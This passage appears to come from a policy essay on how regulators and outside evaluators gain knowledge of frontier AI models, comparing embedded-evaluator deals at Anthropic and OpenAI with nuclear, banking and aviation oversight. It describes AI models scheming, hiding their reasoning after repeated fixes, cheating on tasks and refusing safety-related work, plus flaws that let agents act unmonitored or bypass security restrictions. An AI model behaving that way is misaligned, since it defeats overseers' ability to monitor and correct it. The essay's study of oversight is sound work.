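Thirty days is about 21 business days, so the longest access requested under the American order is close to the shortest considered appropriate under the EU Code. There appears to be no public figure for how long CAISI, the American testing centre, had access to any recent closed model.

Testers also need time to prepare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company started with a limited release to trusted partners at the government's request. According to an Axios report cited in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, this was partly to let the government finish building its testing framework. The testing has given the government some of the knowledge that companies withhold, but outside researchers and foreign regulators can't use whatever officials have learned since then.

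METR is more open about its access to closed models and about what it couldn't check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Its own measurement failed, so its most important judgment, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend.

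OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone after the review. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A month with four companies' internal models

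For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

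This exercise solves two problems with testing before a release. It covered the company and whatever it was running at the time, including a model that the public might never see, and there was no launch deadline. METR published in May, about nine weeks after the window closed, and has since listed a second exercise covering August to October.

METR's evidence went beyond tests. To assess what agents could do, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. To judge whether monitoring a model's reasoning would work, it compared how models performed on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning, but METR explains that it also needed information from the companies. Details of the models' architecture showed that none of them could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also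 stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which METR could not have established by testing a finished model. The report also drew on the work of a METR researcher who had spent weeks inside Anthropic.

The companies could limit what METR published. Any of them could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether any company besides the four that stayed began and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR would mention this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Apart from the omissions noted in the report, METR found nothing important missing, but it adds that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. A regulator trying to understand how a company works might have wanted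 those details most.

METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. Any tester that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their next model will have this problem. But no company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits after they commented.

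### Questions that testing leaves open

Testing usually shows what a model does but not why. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with safety-related work. The refusals might come from a deliberate choice in training or from an unintended side effect. A tester would treat these cases very differently but can't tell them apart from the transcripts. The people who trained the model may not know the cause either, but they know what they changed and when.

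Testing a finished model also doesn't reveal what its makers tried and dropped. If a company tried 20 safety fixes and kept one, a regulator can retest that one but won't learn about the 19 that failed, some of which might have shown that the problem was deeper than the company had assumed. Testing also won't show it what staff saw in daily use. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has those tasks because its own staff gave them to its models, and no outsider could assemble a comparable set.

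Good results can be ambiguous as well. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that showed far fewer bad habits might be better behaved, or it might have learned to hide them during rounds of training in which the developer kept catching it. It would pass the same tests either way. METR considers it impossible to tell which is true through traditional testing before release, because a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems to learn, for instance, how many times the developer had found a problem and trained it away.

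Outsiders have to ask the developer about such things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's claims about automated research, used the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. For a larger study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR interviewed staff, and the company provided internal data over about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). The models behind the recent gains were unreleased, so outsiders could not have tested them without Anthropic's help.

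Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. An outsider who benchmarks each Claude model after its release will eventually see some of the same acceleration, but months later and without learning what caused it.

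## Placing outside evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who test a finished model begin after developers have made the decisions that shaped it. Some evaluators have therefore asked to work inside the companies during training, and Anthropic and OpenAI began to let them in autumn 2026. These embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work on a developer's systems and alongside its staff. How much they can learn, and how much of that reaches a regulator, depends on terms that the developer has a large say in.

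### Why an evaluator would want to be there

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, July 2026) argues in detail for examining a model during training. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, worries mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model would escape detection only if it chose well when to misbehave and if people couldn't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A model might be clumsy or readable early in training but neither by the end. Tests of only the final checkpoint would then find nothing, while tests of copies from the middle of the run might have caught the scheming. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain.

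Well-meaning developers can also remove the evidence themselves. Suppose a team notices its model writing about how to please the program that scores it. The team adds training examples with better-looking reasoning, and the model stops writing about it. Apollo points out that repeatedly noticing and fixing such problems is itself a kind of training. After enough rounds, it is hard to distinguish from directly teaching the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would make the reasoning useless as a warning. Outside evaluators would therefore need to know how many rounds there were.

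Apollo proposes that outsiders get access at three depths:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, they test copies of the model from different points in training.
- In a data inspection, they also read what the model learned from, including example answers, reinforcement learning tasks and transcripts.
- In a process review, the developer records what it saw each time it changed course and what it did about it, and shares that record.

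Much of this can be done remotely. A company could run Apollo's tests on its own checkpoints and email the results, along with a log of its repairs. The case for presence is that such a log would be incomplete. The team decides what counts as a change of course, and it will probably leave out the repair that took ten minutes and the idea it dropped over lunch. An evaluator working nearby can ask about a gap in the log that afternoon.

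Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it intends to carry out such assessments. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes skills developers don't otherwise need, and that one outside group could build those skills by working with several companies. A harder problem is that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so even an evaluator with perfect access wouldn't know exactly what to look for.

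### From the September pledges to the November agreements

Evaluators had already tried embedding on a small scale. METR published the results of one exercise in March 2026. A staff member had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

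On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which commits them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. This is a weaker promise, because an auditor can work from documents without ever visiting the company.

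The first outside evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence, so Accenture is an odd fit, although a firm that large may not depend much on one client.

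METR's arrangement followed on 15 October. The parties had been arguing about publication in the days before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

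Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. An important difference is that resident examiners work for the regulator, whereas METR's staff would have to tell the regulator what they learn.

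OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the announcement. (He is the blogger thezvi.) Each assessor has its own assignment:

- Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
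- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to a further test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

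Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The terms compared

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's conditions unusually plainly and says Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) add details about Apollo. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and the summer pilot at OpenAI.

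| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | One researcher from each | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Length** | Three weeks | No fixed term reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Systems** | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices | Tools roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts |
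| **Staff contact** | Some technical staff | Staff may share what they would share with a colleague working on alignment risk | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers |
| **Internal messaging** | Not reported | Probably, as part of the internal tools | No Slack | No Slack |
| **Publication** | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions; conditions on using what staff say | Its own report, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |
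| **Accounts** | Reuters | Reuters, Infobae, Clubic | Mowshowitz, NPR, Mother Jones | Transluce, NPR |

Anthropic's terms for evaluators are closer to an employee's, but they exclude model architecture. The company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic says Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The exclusion matters because METR relied on such details for its Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year.

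OpenAI's terms give Apollo weaker access to staff but quite strong access to records. Apollo will get checkpoints, training data and a record of what OpenAI changed during training, which is most of what it asked for in July. It may learn more about how many times OpenAI repaired a behaviour from these records than from friendly conversations with staff. But the records contain only what OpenAI wrote down, and OpenAI selects which ones Apollo sees.

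The length of a placement matters too. Six people working for four months comes to about 510 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo's team could watch a substantial piece of training from beginning to end. Transluce's six weeks are about 30 working days per person and run through the end-of-year holidays, when many of the people it wants to talk to are likely to be away.

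Even the larger teams can't read much of what a frontier developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to METR's arrangement on the grounds that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Six people who did nothing but read transcripts for 35 hours a week, at ten minutes each, would read 1,260, or a little over 1 percent. They will depend on someone telling them where to look, so limits on staff contact also limit how well evaluators can use the records.

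### Approved interviewees, no Slack, and attestation

Letting evaluators talk only to approved staff mostly limits their access to unrecorded knowledge, which they get by asking the right person, and hardly affects access to what is already in the files. In the imagined company, three people remember leaving computer code out of the training data. If 300 people worked on the model and the company approved 30 of them without knowing who remembered what, there would be about a 73 percent chance that none of the three was approved. A company would try to approve the most relevant people, which makes including one of the three more likely, but it might also prefer people who are good at explaining things to outsiders.

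The rule for employees who aren't on the list may do more damage. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. People who come forward unasked are valuable because they mention things the evaluator had no reason to suspect. Under this rule, OpenAI learns who they are before they can tell Apollo anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, but an assessor has to know whom to ask for.

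Access to a company's Slack would help outside evaluators. Messages there record who objected to a release, who fixed a fault, and which worries the team dropped. Most of this is withheld knowledge that nobody would think to put in a report. Access would also let evaluators work out which colleagues to interview, as a new employee might. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors will have Slack access.

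Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. Staff misremember things and repeat rumours, so an evaluator who publishes a casual remark may be wrong. Even well-placed employees can be mistaken about their own company, as METR's questions to Anthropic in 2025 showed. An attested statement also carries more weight than a remark because the company has vouched for it.

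How much the rule restricts evaluators depends on whether the fact left evidence they can check. If an engineer mentions the missing code, Apollo can look for it in the training data and publish what it finds. If somebody mentions a checkpoint that was unusually helpful with dangerous chemistry, Apollo can ask for the checkpoint and test it. But if two of the five people who worked on a safety fix think it does nothing, or an engineer feels that a run looked slightly off, there may be nothing to find except their opinion. The company would then have to attest to its own staff's doubts, which it has little reason to do. Evaluators could partly get round this by asking the company to attest to numbers, such as how many of the team advised against using the fix.

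The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models keeps a different kind of knowledge from the public. Outsiders can eventually test released models themselves, but embedded staff are among the few outsiders who can examine internal-only ones. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read them, but a regulator won't unless it is given a copy.

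### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx mainly criticised the assessors' limited access to employees. She said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It also noted that OpenAI had described METR's scope as less expansive than METR's own October proposal. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but said it did not meet Altman's pledge.

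OpenAI answered that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The point about standards is only partly right. No regulator has set any, but METR had published its proposals a month earlier and Anthropic had already agreed to looser terms, so OpenAI had examples to follow. Its promise of deeper access is more credible because a little evidence supports it. The evaluators in the summer pilot couldn't disclose redactions, but Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and intends to follow the pilot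 with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

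KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email that she had once needed for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove. Korbak said managers told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

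OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had repeatedly violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company's research leaders, who said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. The leaders said the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that they agreed with the letter's recommendation on preserving the ability to monitor models. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

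Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published what the three did. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people hadn't seen the evidence either. For evaluators, the effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. If Korbak's account is true, OpenAI fired an employee for doing his job. If OpenAI's is true, even someone whose job included talking to evaluators broke the policy. In both cases, an engineer who hasn't read the policy closely has a good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The three researchers said their dismissal was already having this effect on former colleagues.

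In that climate, staff on an approved list at least know they have permission to talk, but they may still not know how much to say. OpenAI could reduce the fear by telling staff in writing which subjects are off limits and promising not to fire anyone for an honest mistake in an approved interview. Anthropic has come closer to this by naming a few excluded categories and encouraging staff to share the rest.

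California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in the week of the November announcement, probably makes it even harder for employees to speak candidly. Lawyers for a company being sued have good reason to worry about employees discussing incidents with outside evaluators who take notes.

### First results

As of the end of November 2026, neither METR's team at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four assessors appear to have published findings under the new agreements. The earlier exercises are the best evidence so far of what outside evaluators can achieve inside a company. In three weeks at OpenAI, two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in its internal monitoring. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, and another potentially let Codex agents get round security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched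 the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Nobody could have found these flaws by questioning a model through its public interface, so the exercise is good evidence for giving evaluators access to internal systems. It is weaker evidence that sitting among staff helps, because the researchers had code, documentation and people all at once. The task also suited a short visit, because a vulnerability, like a TEA laser, either works or doesn't. Apollo's claim that training did not reward subversion can't be tested that way. Four months may produce a careful argument for or against the claim, and readers will have to decide how far to trust that argument.

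### The second transfer

Even if the terms improve, staff talk freely and an embedded evaluator learns a great deal, the regulator is still outside the company and receives only the evaluator's report. It had hoped to learn more than documents could tell it, but the report is another document. Apollo's proposal has this problem by design, since an outsider reviews sensitive material and reports only the conclusion. That protects trade secrets by leaving out most of what the outsider learned.

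An evaluator's report should still be better than a system card. Evaluators recently lacked the knowledge their readers lack, so they are more likely to notice what needs explaining. The Canadian laser builders didn't think to mention where the capacitor went, but a visitor who had put it in the wrong place would have thought to. Evaluators also write down facts that nobody had recorded, and writing conveys facts fairly well.

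An evaluator's judgment is harder to pass on to a regulator. After months of reading transcripts, an evaluator may be able to tell when a model is hiding something but struggle to explain how. The regulator receives a sentence such as "we found no convincing evidence of subversion", and its value depends on how good the evaluator is at recognising subversion.

Regulators could rely on that trained judgment without trying to copy it, as people rely on a radiologist's, but an evaluator's record is harder to check. Suppose an evaluator has declared 20 models safe and none has caused serious harm. If the cases are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14. At four months each, one after another, 20 assessments would take nearly seven years, and the last model would have little in common with the first.

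Regulators would learn faster from smaller predictions. Before leaving, an evaluator could forecast how often the company's monitors will flag the next model, or whether a particular fix will still work after further training. An assessment might yield 30 such forecasts, and the company's records would show within months which ones had come true. To check them, the evaluator would need some continued access, or the company would have to attest to the outcomes. As far as the published terms show, none of the agreements provides for such forecasts.

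A regulator could also compare the judgments of Apollo and METR, whose assignments at OpenAI overlap because both will look for misbehaviour connected with training. Agreement between them would be some evidence, but weaker than two fully independent opinions, because OpenAI decides what each of them sees. Disagreement would be more useful because it would show the regulator what to ask about.

Evaluators can also state the limits of what they know. METR's November reports on Anthropic show how useful this can be, although they came from a separate project that began before the embedding. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown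 calls*. A regulator with only the public report would have been misled. With METR's conclusion, it knows that the report understates the acceleration, but not by exactly how much, because of Anthropic's redactions.

A list of limits could be even more useful to a regulator with legal powers. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. The European Commission could ask about each declined request under Article 91, and about anything Apollo reports that OpenAI wouldn't attest to. But evaluators can list only the limits they run into, so the list will omit files that nobody mentioned and employees who decided not to get in touch.

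Private briefings would overcome more of the problem, because a regulator can ask questions and the evaluator can show examples. An evaluator who can't describe what a suspicious transcript looks like can still show ten of them. An official who worked through a few hundred with an experienced evaluator would begin to learn how to judge them, and not just hear the evaluator's verdict. In the four-way sort, working through examples together is the remedy for skill-dependent knowledge, and it is more effective in person than in writing.

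So far the companies have received the fullest accounts. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer pilot, while the public received a broad summary. Transluce's complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms don't provide for evaluators to brief a government, and confidentiality agreements would presumably stop them from doing so on their own initiative.

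Regulators may be able to obtain the 61-page report, at least in Europe. Once it is in OpenAI's files, it is withheld knowledge, the kind that legal demands are best at obtaining. The Commission could request it under Article 91 if it bore on compliance. If regulators did this routinely, though, companies might ask evaluators to write less in their private reports and say more aloud, as staff may do with their own memos.

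Confidentiality also limits how evaluators develop their judgment. Apollo argued for outside assessors because they could learn from several companies, but it also distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as an algorithm. Network controls can stop people from copying out the first kind, but they can't make someone forget the second. Anthropic has therefore walled off METR's team, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic, but it also prevents METR's other staff from learning from the team's experience, which would make them better testers.

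The Commission could avoid much of the second transfer by appointing experienced embedded evaluators under Article 92, because they would report directly to it. But the rule about experts' recent contracts with developers could count against people who have just spent four months inside OpenAI, when they know the most.

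## Government inspectors, recruits and secondees

A regulator can avoid this second transfer if its own officials learn about the models first-hand. Some could learn through long contact with the people who build the models, and others could come from the companies with much of the knowledge already. Governments have done both in other industries for decades, but they have also lost such knowledge, in at least one case within months.

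### How much an outsider can learn by contact

Collins's blind test among the gravitational-wave physicists is the best-known attempt to measure this. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), an expert in the subject set seven questions, and Collins, a sociologist who had never done the physics, wrote answers. A physicist from the field did the same. Nine experts compared the two sets and tried to pick out the real physicist (the number of experts comes from the OpenScience Project's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*). Nature reported that seven of them couldn't tell and the other two chose Collins.

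According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins and Evans think of this kind of expertise as fluency in a language. If an expert can't tell the sociologist's answers from the physicists', the sociologist speaks the language as well as they do.

The test had only one candidate, one physicist for comparison and nine judges. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's staff survey, even if none of the nine judges recognises the physicist, up to 28 percent of all such judges might be able to. Collins later took a more elaborate test with more people. One question asked whether two detectors with the same range, but different limits at low frequencies, would be equally good at measuring a pair of stars spiralling together. Judges from the field gave 27 marks to three of their colleagues and 19 to three other physicists, so a physics degree did not make up for being outside the field.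 Collins did about as well as the insiders. An agency that hires a clever machine-learning graduate who has never worked near a frontier model may be hiring the equivalent of one of the other physicists.

Sounding right is easier than judging well, though. Collins could take his time over written answers and didn't have to decide anything. He also had longer to learn than any AI official has had. He began studying the field in 1972, according to Times Higher Education's *The imitation game*, more than 30 years before the first test, while the EU's AI Office dates only from 2024. The physicists also had little reason to hide anything from a sociologist.

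### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power, has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two, according to the NRC. Their daily work may include visiting the control room, reading the operators' logbook entries or watching the operators at work. An inspector who finds a puzzling entry can walk over and ask the person who wrote it, which a reader of Meta's published logbook can't do.

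NRC (1997) lists three purposes for the programme: to know more about conditions at the plants, to verify the operators' performance independently, and to respond better to incidents. It also says that keeping inspectors objective has been a main concern from the start.

The NRC's rules are meant to keep inspectors objective. Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors, and they can stay at one plant for no more than seven years (NRC, 2022). They also inspect other sites, which the NRC's *Resident Inspector* lists as another way to keep them objective. Those inspections let them see how other plants do the same job.

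The United States has more than 50 nuclear power plants with two inspectors at each, or more than 100 inspectors in all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can still waste their knowledge by assigning them to the wrong type of reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a recruit with long experience of one type who was working on the other. Another recruit, straight from college, did very well in training on one type, and the NRC then sent them to a plant of the other type, although it had been running a course on that type at the same time. The Union is a long-standing critic of the NRC, and these are only two cases, but a personnel office can easily make this mistake if it treats inspectors as interchangeable.

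The NRC tracks its inspectors' experience through regular analyses of their years of service, their turnover and the staffing of each site. It also distinguishes between work that needs a resident inspector and work that doesn't. According to an NRC policy document, when residents are away, regional managers can approve other staff, such as technical reviewers, to cover a site after they have read recent event reports, the emergency procedures and a description of the resident's role. So the agency thinks a competent colleague can learn enough from documents to stand in temporarily.

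A reactor is much easier to get to know than an AI company. It stays in one place and changes slowly, and inspectors check it against detailed federal requirements. An inspector who has spent five years at a plant knows it well, but an official who had spent five years at OpenAI by 2026 would have started before ChatGPT existed and had to relearn much of the job several times.

### Bank examiners and capture

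Teams of government examiners work all year on the premises of the largest American banks, and Anthropic had this arrangement in mind when it compared embedded evaluators to bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One told him of seeing "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. Regulatory capture means that regulators come to share the views of the industry they regulate, or to serve its interests.

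Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later made the same complaint with better evidence. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 after about seven months. She said this was because she wouldn't soften her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversation with colleagues. On the recordings, they worry about one of Goldman's deals and then raise it with the bank only mildly.

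The examiners that Beim and Segarra described worked inside the bank, knew its staff and could ask for almost any document. But they found it hard to say unwelcome things to people they would see again the next morning, and more access would not have helped with that.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had outside supervisors review its methods in 2013. They warned that examiners who worked permanently at one bank might lose their objectivity, and suggested that the OCC reconsider how many it kept on site. The OCC responded in 2014 with plans for formal rotation between banks. Examiners based in the OCC's own offices could probably also compare banks more easily, since they could talk informally with examiners of other banks, but they would have fewer chances to hear what a bank's staff say in informal conversation.

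### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, because the manufacturers have far more engineers than it does. At the time of the 737 MAX, around 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed and to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

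An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted had described the MCAS software in pieces rather than as one complete function. The FAA wasn't fully aware of how the software had changed, though many people at Boeing were. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

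Some of this was plain withholding, but delegation made it harder to catch. Boeing's employees did the detailed checking and learned from it, while the FAA staff who approved the results had fewer and fewer chances to learn, much like engineers who approve an agent's code. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 percent of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure in this work. The employees doing the checks knew the aircraft but depended on Boeing for their jobs. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over who does this work and protected these employees' communication with the agency.

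California's voluntary audits and the White House Accord would also rely on people outside government to do the checking. Unless officials sometimes repeat part of that work themselves, an AI regulator could end up in the position the FAA was in, with approved assessors who understand the models but no staff who can tell whether the assessors are right.

### The thrifts that lost their examiners

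An accident of American politics shows what happens when a supervisor loses its experienced staff but the rules stay the same. In the 1980s, regional offices of the Federal Home Loan Bank system supervised thrifts, savings banks that mostly lend for mortgages. The office for the ninth district, which included Texas and Arkansas, was in Little Rock, and Texas politicians had wanted it since the 1950s. They got it in 1983, after Arkansas had lost influence in Congress, and the office had to move to Dallas "as rapidly as possible", according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides on the case.

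Most of the staff didn't go. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, and that most of the remaining 11 were low-level administrators. Two field agents covered almost 500 thrifts between them, in an area about twice the size of Texas. Even with no travel or other work, they would have had about one working day a year for each thrift.

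*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compared these thrifts with thrifts in other districts under identical regulations. The ninth-district thrifts took on much more risk. About two years later, regulators brought in examiners from other parts of the country in an emergency, and the additional risk-taking stopped. The damage lasted, however, and more of the affected thrifts failed, at greater cost. The published version (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) adds that the thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. The depleted office also took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

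Texas had an oil boom and a property crash in the same decade, but a comparison in Kandrac and Schlusche's slides helps to rule these out as the explanation for the failures. The comparison is with commercial banks in the same district, which had the same local economy but different supervisors. It is also hard to see why an oil boom would have ended just when the new examiners arrived.

The district lost experience and staff at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects. But the rules and the thrifts' paperwork were still there, and they didn't restrain the thrifts without people to use them. The examiners who ended the risk-taking were new to the district. They knew how to examine a thrift but didn't know these thrifts, and that seems to have been enough. For AI, this suggests that general skill in reading a developer's evidence may be more useful to a government than familiarity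 with any one company.

### Rotation

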